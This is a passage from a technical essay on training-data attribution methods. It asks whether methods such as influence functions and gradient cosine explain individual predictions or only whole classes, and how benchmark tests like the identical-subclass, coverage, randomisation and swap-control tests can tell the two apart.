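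The dispute matters most for outliers. In a deep network, an outlier can rank high because of flat directions of the loss, where a small error in the curvature or different damping changes the estimate considerably. It could therefore top many lists because of a real effect or an estimation error.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, study an error that occurs even in linear models. The usual formula keeps the Hessian fixed when an example is removed. But each example contributes to the curvature, so removing it also removes some of the resistance to moving the parameters. The usual estimate is therefore too small. Rubinstein and Hopkins correct it by using the Hessian of the remaining examples. For a two-class linear classifier, this only requires dividing by one number:

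corrected influence = influence / (1 − h_i), where h_i = p_i (1 − p_i) x_i · H⁻¹ x_i

Here x_i is the input vector of training example i, p_i is its predicted probability for one of the two classes, and H is the sum of the examples' Hessians instead of their average. The leverage h_i lies between 0 and 1 and is large when example i supplies much of the curvature in the direction of x_i.

Suppose x_i · H⁻¹ x_i is 3 for three training examples. If the model gives the first example's label a probability of 0.99, the correction multiplies its influence by 1.03. For a probability of 0.10 the factor is 1.37, and for 0.50 it is 4. The correction therefore increases the influence of examples the model is unsure about more than that of examples it gets badly wrong.

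This factor depends only on the training example, so it multiplies a whole column of the table of scores. The correction can change which training example ranks first, but the scores still have the form u_i · v_t. More accurate estimates of the effect of removing a training example therefore don't necessarily make the lists differ more between inputs, and they could make the lists more alike by raising the same few examples for many inputs.

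Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the correction on images, emails and sound recordings. They removed between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the training examples, refitted the classifier and compared the actual changes with the estimates. The corrected estimates matched the actual changes in essentially every case, while ordinary influence usually underestimated them. The two estimates agreed when there were many more training examples than parameters. On a task with 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish and 2,048 features, ordinary influence was accurate only with a strong penalty on the weights.

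They also added a mislabeled test image to the training set and estimated how removing it would change the model's output for that image. Ordinary influence again tended to underestimate the change.

These comparisons measure the size of the effects, but an explanation uses only their order. Underestimating every effect by half would leave every list unchanged. The lists can change only because leverage differs between training examples, and the comparisons don't show how often these differences change the top few examples.

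The classifiers in these experiments used fixed features, most of them from pretrained networks. Retraining a whole deep network without an example could change the features too, so the experiments support the removal reading for a final layer but don't settle the dispute about deep networks. The retraining study by Barshan and colleagues also favoured influence functions, because its linear digit classifier had about 8,000 parameters, far fewer than the number of training digits.

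### What the final layer treats alike

A shared ranking can also be accurate for methods that use only the final layer. If that layer receives almost the same features for every cat, as it would under neural collapse, it treats the cats almost identically, and a class-level list correctly describes its behaviour.

The class scores depend on an input only through its last-layer features. If the difference between a cat in snow and a cat on a sofa has disappeared by the last layer, it can't affect the prediction, however clear it was in an earlier layer.

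The earlier layers still matter, though, because they also learned from the training data. Two cats can reach the same last-layer features by different routes, and different training examples may have taught the network each route. A small invented network shows how. It has one input for pointed ears, x₁, and one for whiskers, x₂, and combines them into a single feature:

f = v₁ x₁ + v₂ x₂

After training, v₁, v₂ and the final weight are all 1. Test cat P shows only ears, with inputs (1, 0), and test cat Q shows only whiskers, with inputs (0, 1). Both have f = 1, so the final layer can't distinguish them. Training cats M and N have the same inputs as P and Q, respectively. The gradient products, leaving out the residuals, which are the same for both training cats, are:

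| Training cat | Final layer only, P and Q | All layers, P and Q |
|---|---|---|
| M (ears) | 1 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| N (whiskers) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 2 |

With the final layer alone, the training examples get the same scores for P as for Q. With all the layers, M ranks highest for P and N ranks highest for Q, because only M contributed to v₁ and only N to v₂. If every training cat had shown only whiskers, nothing in the training data would have led the network to connect ears with cats, and it might have missed P while still recognising Q.

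Hanawa and colleagues provide evidence that real networks keep such differences in their earlier layers. They randomly merged the original classes of several data sets into two classes, trained networks on the merged labels, and plotted the activations of all hidden layers together in two dimensions. Handwritten digits and questions formed fairly clear clusters by original class, while CIFAR-10 images and news articles formed only vague ones. They conclude that the networks capture the original classes, though perhaps imperfectly.

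Plots like these are weak evidence, because examples can cluster by original class simply because their inputs are similar. The same researchers also measured how often the most similar training example, by cosine, came from the test input's original class. These figures allow a comparison between layers:

| Data and model | Raw input | Last layer | All hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small convolutional network | 95% | 89% | 98% |
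| Questions, recurrent network | 82% | 75% | 77% |
| News articles, recurrent network | 49% | 54% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 31% | 33% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 29% | 32% | 71% |

For digits, the raw pixels alone reach 95 per cent, so the clusters are little evidence of what the network learned. The result for MobileNetV2, a larger image network, is much more informative. Its last layer does hardly better than raw pixels, while all its hidden layers together reach 71 per cent. The network therefore distinguished the original classes fairly well at some stage and then lost most of the distinction. The last layer kept some of it, since it does better than the 20 per cent expected from guessing within the correct merged class if each merged class contained five original classes.

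Similar activations don't prove that one example influenced the prediction for another. Gradient cosine over all the parameters comes closer to measuring that influence, and for MobileNetV2 it selected an example from the original class 54 per cent of the time. This suggests that a ranking based on the whole network can separate inputs that look much alike at the final layer.

The person producing the explanation chooses which layers to include, often limiting them to save computation, as Sarvmaili and colleagues did. A shared list computed from the final layer supports the claim that this layer treats the inputs alike, but not that the whole network does.

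### Which question the ranking answers

Someone checking a training set for wrong labels needs one ranking of the whole set, such as one by self-influence. A separate list for each test input would only create more work.

Some of the practitioners whom Nguyen and colleagues interviewed wanted to find faulty training data, while others wanted examples similar to a particular input. One wanted examples that the model classifies with high confidence, because these tend to represent what it has learned. A class-level list would suit that last purpose well.

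In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues gave developers two errors to investigate, a misclassified bird and a wrong credit decision. The developers chose whether to rank training examples by the effect of removing them, changing their labels or giving them ten times the weight. They chose removal 38 per cent of the time, a changed label 23 per cent and extra weight 39 per cent, with no statistically significant preference.

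To a first approximation, removal and extra weight give the same ranking, because both change the contribution of the same gradient. Changing a label can give a very different one. With two classes, relabelling a training image that the network fits at 0.99 changes its residual from (−0.01, 0.01) to (0.99, −0.99). For an image fitted at 0.10, the residual changes from (−0.90, 0.90) to (0.10, −0.10). The change is (1, −1) in both cases, so the badly fitted image loses its advantage. For the three training cats from the earlier example, leaving out curvature, the estimated effects are:

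| Training image | Removing it, tests 1 and 2 | Changing its label, tests 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | 0.002 and 0.0014 | 0.20 and 0.14 |
| Less typical cat | 0.014 and 0.020 | 0.14 and 0.20 |
| Badly fitted cat | 0.036 and 0.036 | 0.04 and 0.04 |

Ranking training examples by the effect of removing them puts the badly fitted cat first for both test inputs, but ranking them by the effect of relabelling them puts each input's own match first. Both rankings can be correct for the same model. The relabelling estimates are less reliable for well-fitted examples, because changing the label of such an example disturbs the model far more than removing it does.

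The developers also always chose to see at least three training examples, and in 64 per cent of cases they chose ten, the most the interface allowed. Some pointed out that one error may represent a wider problem, and wanted to group similar errors before looking for the cause. A developer can add up each training example's scores over such a group, and the resulting shared list is appropriate because the question is about the whole group.

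| Question | Suitable ranking | Should lists repeat? |
|---|---|---|
| Which training labels should I check first? | Self-influence | Yes, one list for the training set |
| What does the final layer rely on for cats? | Average representer values for the class | Yes, one list per class |
| What might have caused this group of errors? | Total influence on the group | Yes, one list per group |
| Which removals would change this prediction most? | Influence, if the estimates are accurate | Yes, if the same examples affect many predictions |
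| Why does this input score higher than others in its class? | Scores minus their class average | Not across the whole class |

Nematov and colleagues choose examples to suit the user's purpose. They sort influential training examples into four groups, according to whether each example supports or opposes the prediction and whether it has the predicted label. For a correct prediction, the user sees supporting examples, whatever their label. For an ambiguous one, the user sees supporting examples with the predicted label and opposing examples with a different label. For a wrong prediction, the user sees all four groups. Within each group, the method favours examples that the model represents similarly to the test input, so an outlier can appear if it resembles that input.

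They tested whether the lists would reveal rules that they had planted in a collection of text messages. For one rule, they added 110 messages in French and labelled 88 as spam and 22 as legitimate. They then explained the predictions for French test messages and counted how many of the listed training messages were French:

| Method | Supporting examples | Opposing examples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain influence | 93% | 91% |
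| Relative influence | 59% | 25% |
| AIDE | 99% | 90% |

Relative influence did even worse on two other rules, one about short messages with a question mark and one about messages with four digits in a row. Nematov and colleagues think this is because it treats examples with high loss as outliers. Conflicting labels make the messages covered by a rule hard to fit, so a correction that removes outliers also removes the evidence of the rule.

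A shared list would be a good answer in this test because the French messages all get their predicted label for the same reason. A method that returned the same French training messages for all of them would get a perfect score. The test is less informative about the advantage of AIDE over plain influence, because AIDE favours similar messages and a simple search for similar messages would probably also find French ones. Nematov and colleagues did not include such a search in the comparison.

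Nematov and colleagues also asked 33 volunteers to rate AIDE's explanations of a correct, a wrong and an ambiguous prediction. Most found them helpful, but the volunteers saw no explanations from other methods, because the researchers worried that volunteers would guess which method they preferred. The ratings therefore can't show whether matching the examples to the user's purpose works better than giving everyone the same list.

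## Tests that tell class-level from instance-level explanations

Researchers have tested attribution methods in many ways, and scores from separate studies are often not comparable. *quanda* (Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues, 2024) is a software toolkit that collects eight of these tests so that anyone can run them on the same model. Its demonstration includes a method that scores training examples at random, which shows what test score a method can get without any information. A class-level method, however, is uninformative in a different way from random scoring.

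### Four baseline rankers

A baseline ranker is a deliberately uninformative way of listing training examples. Four of them are enough to show what each test rewards:

- One fixed list per class: somebody picks five training examples for each class, and every input with that predicted class gets those five.
- Random examples of the predicted class, drawn again for each input.
- Nearest neighbours in pixels, which ignore the model. For text and tables, the equivalent is to compare the raw inputs.
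- Another same-class input's list: the lists come from a real method, but somebody has shuffled them among the test inputs of each predicted class.

Shuffling a method's lists of training examples across inputs changes only which list goes with which input, and an instance-level explanation depends on that match. If the shuffled lists score the same as the originals, the test can't show whether the method explains individual predictions.

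### Finding wrong labels

Sui and colleagues compared the methods numerically by testing how well they found wrong labels. They flipped 20 to 30 per cent of the training labels and used each method to rank the training examples by how suspicious they looked. They then corrected labels in that order, retraining the model after every 5 per cent. After they had checked 40 per cent of the car and horse images, RPS-LJE had found about 3 per cent more of the wrong labels than the original representer points, or around 60 images. On the film reviews, its lead was about 1 per cent. These leads are small, even though the two methods return very different lists of training examples for the same four cars.

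The search cannot detect this difference because it uses self-scores, the score of each training example for its own prediction. The calculation uses no test inputs, so a method can return the same list for every car without doing worse in the search.

Sarvmaili and colleagues found the opposite combination. They flipped 100 labels at a time in CIFAR-10 and ranked the images by κ(a, a), the Stein kernel of each data point with itself. The full version of HD-Explain, whose lists varied far more than those of the older methods, had little ability to find the flipped labels. With the default kernel, k(a, a) is 1 and its gradient is zero, so the self-score reduces to:

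κ(a, a) = 2γD + ‖s_a‖²

Only the length of one gradient differs between images. All the comparisons between data points, which make HD-Explain's lists vary, no longer appear.

Bareeva and colleagues offer an alternative that does use test inputs. It ranks training examples by the sum of each example's scores over the whole test set. Shuffling the rows of scores within a class leaves every total unchanged, so this version cannot tell class-level from instance-level explanations either.

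### The class of the top example

The identical class test, from Hanawa and colleagues, checks whether the top-ranked training example's label matches the class predicted for the test input. They argue that users will see an explanation such as "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog" as an error, and they cite evidence that people stop relying on an algorithm after seeing it err. The test is reasonable for explanations meant to persuade, but less reasonable as a test of accuracy, because a training image with another label can support a prediction, as the dog did in the earlier example with three classes.

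If a method returns the same list of training cats for every input classified as a cat, it gets a perfect score on this test for those inputs. It also does so if it picks the cats at random. Shuffling a method's lists within each predicted class does not change its score.

Gradient cosine scored 0.996 on average. The cosine between the residuals is never negative for two examples with the same label, so it pushes examples of the predicted class to the top whatever the input looks like. The near-perfect score is therefore no evidence that the lists suit individual inputs.

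### The subclass of the top example

Hanawa and colleagues' identical subclass test is much more informative. It uses their networks trained on classes randomly merged into two, A and B. For CIFAR-10, cats, trucks and frogs might all be labeled A. For each test input that the network classifies correctly, they check whether the top-ranked training example comes from the same original class. The top example for a cat must be another cat, although the network only had to learn that both are A.

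A fixed list now fails most of the time. If the top example for "A" is a frog, it is right only for the frogs in "A". With ten equally common original classes, the two fixed lists are right for two classes, or 20 per cent of inputs, however the classes were divided. Random examples of the predicted class also average 20 per cent. Shuffled lists can't do better than 20 per cent, because shuffling removes any connection between the top example and the input's original class.

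Hanawa and colleagues ran both tests on six data sets of images, text and tables with several models. They used 500 test inputs and repeated everything ten times. The table gives average success rates. The last row is a calculation that assumes the original classes are equally common.

| Ranking | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence | 0.779 | 0.659 |
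| Gradient product | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Distance between raw inputs | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| One fixed list per class | 1.000 | about 0.33 |

The fixed lists reach 0.33 rather than 0.20 because some of the data sets have only four, six or seven original classes. Influence does no better than these lists, gradient product does slightly better, and gradient cosine does far better.

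Relative influence looks good until we compare it with raw inputs. Its average leaves out one large image network for which the inverse Hessian took too long to compute. On the 12 remaining combinations of data and model, raw distance averages 0.67, marginally more than relative influence. The comparison also depends heavily on the data. For handwritten digits and a small convolutional network, raw distance succeeds 93 per cent of the time and gradient cosine 97 per cent, so the test barely separates them. On CIFAR-10 with the same kind of network, the rates are:

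| Ranking | Identical subclass, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | 43% |
| Distance between pixels | 29% |
| Gradient product | 24% |
| One fixed list per class | 20% |
| Relative influence | 15% |
| Influence | 6% |

Two methods do worse here than a fixed list. Presumably their top examples often come from the wrong merged class, since an image drawn from the whole training set would be right 10 per cent of the time.

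Hanawa and colleagues also tried ranking by the residual cosine alone, and its success rate on this test was around chance. This is expected, because with two classes the residuals of all training examples with the same label point in the same direction, so the residual cosine gives them all the same score. Any above-chance success of gradient cosine must therefore come from the rest of the gradient.

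A stricter version, which requires all top ten examples to share the input's original class, works badly. On CIFAR-10, gradient cosine passes for 1 per cent of inputs with the small network and 6 per cent with the large one. A fixed list of ten frogs for "A" and ten ships for "B" would pass for 20 per cent. The stricter rule favours uniform lists, which class-level methods are good at producing. Averaging the share of correct examples over the ten places would avoid this.

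Even the ordinary version of the test only checks whether a ranking separates the original classes, so a method that returned one list for all cats and another for all frogs would score 100 per cent. The test also assumes that the network still distinguishes cats from frogs after the classes are merged. If it doesn't, a ranking that accurately reflects this would fail.

### Planted patterns

Researchers can create their own subclasses by planting a pattern in the training data. Bareeva and colleagues did this with Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. They put a yellow box on 20 per cent of the pomegranate images and added 200 sketches of pandas with the label "basketball". A network trained on this data may learn to use the box as a shortcut. The test is whether the method ranks the boxed training images above the others when it explains a boxed test image. The panda sketches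 are used in a similar test.

A single ranking for each class can pass both tests. All the boxed test images considered have the predicted class "pomegranate", so a fixed ranking for "pomegranate" that puts boxed training images first gets a perfect score. The tests lack a control set of ordinary pomegranate images. If the boxed training images also rank first for those, the method has identified something about the class rather than about the boxed test images. About a fifth of randomly chosen training examples from the predicted class would be boxed.

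Sindlinger and colleagues' test, which checks whether a method finds the training sentences that carry a certain fact, has a similar limit. A method that returned the same list of those sentences for every query about that fact would get a perfect score. The test can therefore show whether a method distinguishes between facts, but not whether it distinguishes between two queries about the same fact.

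Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), from the same group as the AIDE work, use planted rules in text messages in a separate paper, *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*. They define correctness as the share of listed examples that meet the rule's condition, such as being in French. They first checked that the model had learned each rule, and found that it followed the rule on 83 to 92 per cent of the test messages that a rule covered. The subclass test would benefit from a similar check. But as with the boxes, a method that gave the same list of French examples for every French message would score perfectly.

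### Counting distinct examples

Coverage addresses repetition directly. In Bareeva and colleagues' toolkit it appears as "Top-K Cardinality", and they credit it to Barshan and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, with five places for each test image, ten fixed class lists contain 50 different images, so their coverage is 0.1 per cent. For T test inputs and k random examples each from a training set of n, the expected number of different examples is:

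n (1 − (1 − k/n)^T)

On CIFAR-10 this amounts to 63 per cent coverage, compared with 53 per cent for relative influence and 10 per cent for plain influence. Drawing only from the predicted class also gives 63 per cent if the classes are equally common.

Coverage clearly exposes fixed lists. But random choice scores higher than relative influence, and a program that gave each test image five arbitrary training images, never using one twice, would score 100 per cent. Bareeva and colleagues treat a higher value as better, which is right only for methods already known to choose relevant examples. Shuffling the lists does not change coverage, because the count ignores which input each list belongs to.

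Coverage also depends on the number of test inputs and the length of the lists. With 1,000 test images, choosing training examples at random would give 95 per cent coverage. With 100,000, no method could exceed 10 per cent, because the training set would run out of new examples. Coverage figures are comparable only when the training set, test set and list length are the same.

Nematov and colleagues measure repetition in more detail. The popularity of a training example is the share of explanations in which it appears, so it reveals a single image that leads hundreds of lists, which coverage can hide. In their network for telling dogs from fish, the popular examples usually had high loss. Overlap is the average, over random pairs of test inputs, of the number of examples on both lists divided by the number on either. The results for lists of five are:

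| Method | Relevance | Distinct examples | Overlap | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.52 | 0.059 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Datamodels | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| Relative influence | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

Datamodels are an alternative to influence functions that requires a lot of compute. The method involves training many networks on random subsets of the data and fitting a linear model that predicts the output for one test input from the examples in each subset. The correctness figures come from the text messages, and the other figures come from the photographs.

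Nematov and colleagues define the values in the distinct-examples column as the number of different training examples used, optionally divided by the size of the training set. That number can't fall as lists get longer, since the top ten include the top two. Yet their values for influence fall from 0.095 for lists of two to 0.040 for lists of ten. They probably also divided by the length of the list, which would make the figure a form of coverage.

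An overlap of 0.14 is also hard to interpret. Two lists of five that share one example have an overlap of 0.11, so influence lists share roughly one example on average. With two equally common classes, if only inputs of the same class share examples, the overlap within a class is about 0.28 and the lists are partly class-level. If sharing is equally common between classes, the lists are partly global. Fixed class lists would have an overlap of 0.5 over all pairs but 1 within each class. Reporting overlap separately for pairs within a class and pairs between classes would distinguish these cases.

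Relevance is the average similarity between a test image and its listed examples, measured on features from a pretrained network, so a nearest-neighbour search on those features gets the best possible score by definition. Relative influence ranks first on relevance and variety but last on correctness, so a list can look specific to its test image without reflecting what the model learned.

### Recovering an altered training image

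Sarvmaili and colleagues define the hit rate as the share of altered copies of training images whose explanation includes the original image. With added noise, HD-Explain had a hit rate above 80 per cent, while the older methods reached at most about 10 per cent. HD-Explain's coverage was also substantially higher.

When each class has 5,000 training images, a fixed list of five per class contains the original only 0.1 per cent of the time. Random and shuffled lists do about equally badly. The hit rate, unlike coverage, depends on which list belongs to which input.

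Ranking training images by pixel distance, however, would score close to 100 per cent. The noise had a standard deviation of about a hundredth of the usual variation in each pixel value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, so if we measure each in units of its usual variation, the squared distance between a noisy copy and its original is about 0.3, compared with about 6,100 between two unrelated images. Another training image would have to be almost a duplicate of the original to be closer to the noisy copy. HD-Explain's default kernel depends on exactly this distance, so we can infer little about how it uses the network from its success under noise.

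Mirroring the image is a better test because it breaks the match between pixels, and HD-Explain did worse on it. The hit rates of methods that use last-layer features fell less, partly because Sarvmaili and colleagues had trained the networks on mirrored and noisy images. With the same network, replacing HD-Explain's default kernel with one that falls more slowly with distance raised its hit rate considerably. A pixel search that also tried each image mirrored would recover nearly every original.

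Sarvmaili and colleagues assume that the original is the best explanation of its copy. This is often false when training examples are ranked by the effect of removing them. The typical cat, for example, came last for the test input it matched exactly. An accurate leave-one-out ranking would therefore do poorly on their test.

### Randomising the model

To check whether a ranking depends on the model, Hanawa and colleagues adapted a test that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018 for pixel explanations. They rank the training examples for the same test input twice, once with the trained network and once with a randomly initialised one, and compute the correlation between the two rankings. The explanation method passes if the correlation is near zero.

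Pixel neighbours have a correlation of exactly 1, so they fail. Random examples pass, since two random orders are uncorrelated. Shuffled lists pass if the original method does. Fixed class lists pass if they are derived from the model, for instance by averaging its scores over each class.

Influence, relative influence, gradient product and gradient cosine all passed, with average correlations between −0.08 and 0.06 on every data set. Similarity measures based on hidden layers sometimes failed. The cosine over all hidden layers had a correlation of 0.78 for the digits, but only 0.02 for the large CIFAR-10 network. The result for the digits suggests that even an untrained network preserves much of the similarity between its inputs. Because results varied this much, passing on one data set is weak evidence that a measure will pass on another.

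The correlation test has a loophole because it covers the entire training set, whereas a user sees only five examples. A ranker could put the five nearest pixel neighbours first and order the other 49,995 images by gradient cosine. Its correlation would be close to zero, although the five visible examples would not depend on the model at all. Comparing the top-five lists from the two networks closes the loophole, since this ranker would return the same five images both times. HD-Explain would be a good candidate for this check, because one term of its kernel is the same for every network. Sarvmaili and colleagues did not include the check among their metrics.

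### Predicting the effect of retraining

The linear datamodelling score, which Park and colleagues proposed in 2023, compares attribution scores with the results of actual retraining. Bareeva and colleagues describe the procedure for one test input:

1. Draw m random subsets of the training set.
2. Train a new network on each subset and record its output for the test input.
3. Predict each output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset.
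4. Compute the rank correlation between the m predictions and the m actual outputs.

The final score is the average correlation over all test inputs. The same m networks are used for every test input, but m has to be large enough for a meaningful correlation. Randomness in retraining also limits the correlation any method can reach.

A high score does not show that the rankings are specific to each input. Some training subsets contain more good photographs of cats than others, and networks trained on them will give higher cat scores to most cats. A method's scores can predict this even if they describe only the class. The natural comparison is a class-average score vector, which averages the method's scores over all test inputs with the same predicted class and is used for each of those inputs.

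The training points A, B and C show how well such a vector can do. For the test input at B, their scores were 0.54, 0.097 and 0.065. Averaging over the inputs at B and C gives 0.54, 0.081 and 0.081. The predicted outputs for the three subsets of two are:

| Subset | Individual scores | Class-average scores |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.637 | 0.621 |
| A and C | 0.605 | 0.621 |
| B and C | 0.162 | 0.162 |

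If the actual outputs follow the order of the individual scores, those scores have a rank correlation of 1 with the outputs, but the class averages still reach 0.87. In a larger case where 80 per cent of the variation in outputs is common to the whole class, a perfect class-level vector would have a correlation of about 0.89. A method with no information about individual inputs could therefore get a datamodelling score of 0.6.

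If a method's individual scores predict better than its class averages, the individual part adds information. The reverse result is harder to interpret because averaging also removes estimation errors, so the averages can predict better even when the individual differences are real. Comparing differences between inputs avoids this problem. For two test inputs of the same class, the test subtracts one output from the other for each subset, then correlates these differences with the predicted ones. A class-average vector predicts a difference of zero for every subset, so its correlation is undefined. For the inputs at B and C, the individual scores predict differences of 0.032, −0.032 and 0.

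### Exchanging lists between inputs

A swap control is a more direct test of whether an explanation is instance-level. If a list of training examples explains one particular prediction, removing those examples should affect that prediction more than removing the examples listed for another input of the same class.

Write E(t, L) for the rise in the loss on test input t after somebody removes the examples in list L and retrains. For two inputs t and t′ of the same predicted class, with lists L and L′, the advantage of the right lists over the swapped ones is:

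[E(t, L) + E(t′, L′)] − [E(t, L′) + E(t′, L)]

The formula needs both inputs, because some lists affect every prediction strongly. For example, with the three cats from earlier, gradient cosine ranks the typical cat first for test 1 and the less typical cat first for test 2. If we treat the estimated effects as the real ones, removing the typical cat raises the loss by 0.002 on test 1 and 0.0014 on test 2, and removing the less typical cat raises it by 0.014 on test 1 and 0.020 on test 2.

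Over both inputs, the right images raise the loss by 0.022 and the swapped ones by 0.0154, an advantage of 0.0066. Gradient cosine seems to have failed if we look at test 1 alone, where the swapped image has seven times the effect of the right one. The less typical cat has larger effects on both inputs, especially on the one it matches.

Fixed class lists have an advantage of exactly zero if every retraining uses the same random seed, because swapping them changes nothing. Random lists average zero, and already shuffled lists average zero or slightly less. Pixel neighbours could have a positive advantage if similar images affect one another's predictions, so the control can't exclude them.

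If the effects of removing single examples roughly add up, an accurate ranking by those effects can't have a negative advantage. Each input's list contains the examples whose removal affects that input most, so removing another list of the same length can't have a larger effect. A clearly negative advantage would therefore show that the estimates are wrong.

The test needs only one retraining per test input, so 100 inputs, ten from each class, require 100 retrainings. Evaluating each retrained network on all ten inputs of the same class gives 100 effects of removing an input's own list and 900 of removing a list swapped in from another input. Barshan and colleagues could have made this comparison with the digit classifiers they had already retrained, although removing more than one image at a time would make small differences easier to detect.

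An advantage of zero can mean either that the method missed the individual causes or that there were none. The subset networks from the datamodelling score can help distinguish these cases. If the outputs for two cats rise and fall together in every retraining, apart from variation between random seeds, then no list of training examples could affect one cat more than the other, and a shared list is correct.

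### The smallest sufficient set

The table shows the scores the four baseline rankers would get. Where the scores depend on the number of test images or the list length, it uses CIFAR-10 with 10,000 test images and lists of five. For the pixel neighbours in the class and subclass tests, it uses Hanawa and colleagues' small network.

| Test | Fixed list per class | Random, same class | Pixel neighbours | Shuffled lists |
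|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, by self-scores | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Identical class | 100% | 100% | 26% | Same as the method's own |
| Identical subclass | 20% | 20% | 29% | At most 20% |
| Coverage | 0.1% | 63% | Depends on the data | Same as the method's own |
| Hit rate, added noise | 0.1% | 0.1% | Near 100% | About 0.1% |
| Hit rate, mirrored | 0.1% | 0.1% | Lower | About 0.1% |
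| Same top five after randomising the model | Depends on who chose the list | Almost never | Always | As rarely as for the method |
| Datamodelling score, minus the class average's | 0 | Below 0 | Depends on the data | 0 or below |
| Swap control | 0 | 0 | Can be positive | 0 or slightly below |

The hit rate on mirrored images comes closest to excluding all four rankers, but it isn't safe to rely on alone, because a pixel search that tries both orientations passes it and an accurate ranking by removal fails it.

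The identical subclass test and the randomisation test are enough, provided the randomisation test is applied to the visible lists. On CIFAR-10, fixed, random and shuffled lists score no more than 20 per cent on the subclass test. Pixel neighbours can score higher, but they are the same five images for a trained network and a random one. Both tests take little compute, since they need only one network trained on merged classes and one untrained network. In Hanawa and colleagues' results, gradient cosine does well on both tests. It scores 43 and 54 per cent on the subclass test for the two convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, and its rank correlations on the randomisation test are near zero, although Hanawa and colleagues did not compare the top-five lists.

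A method that returned one list for all cats and another for all frogs would still pass this pair of tests. Replacing the subclass test with the swap control, and exchanging lists only between inputs of the same original class, would exclude that method too. This requires one retraining per list.
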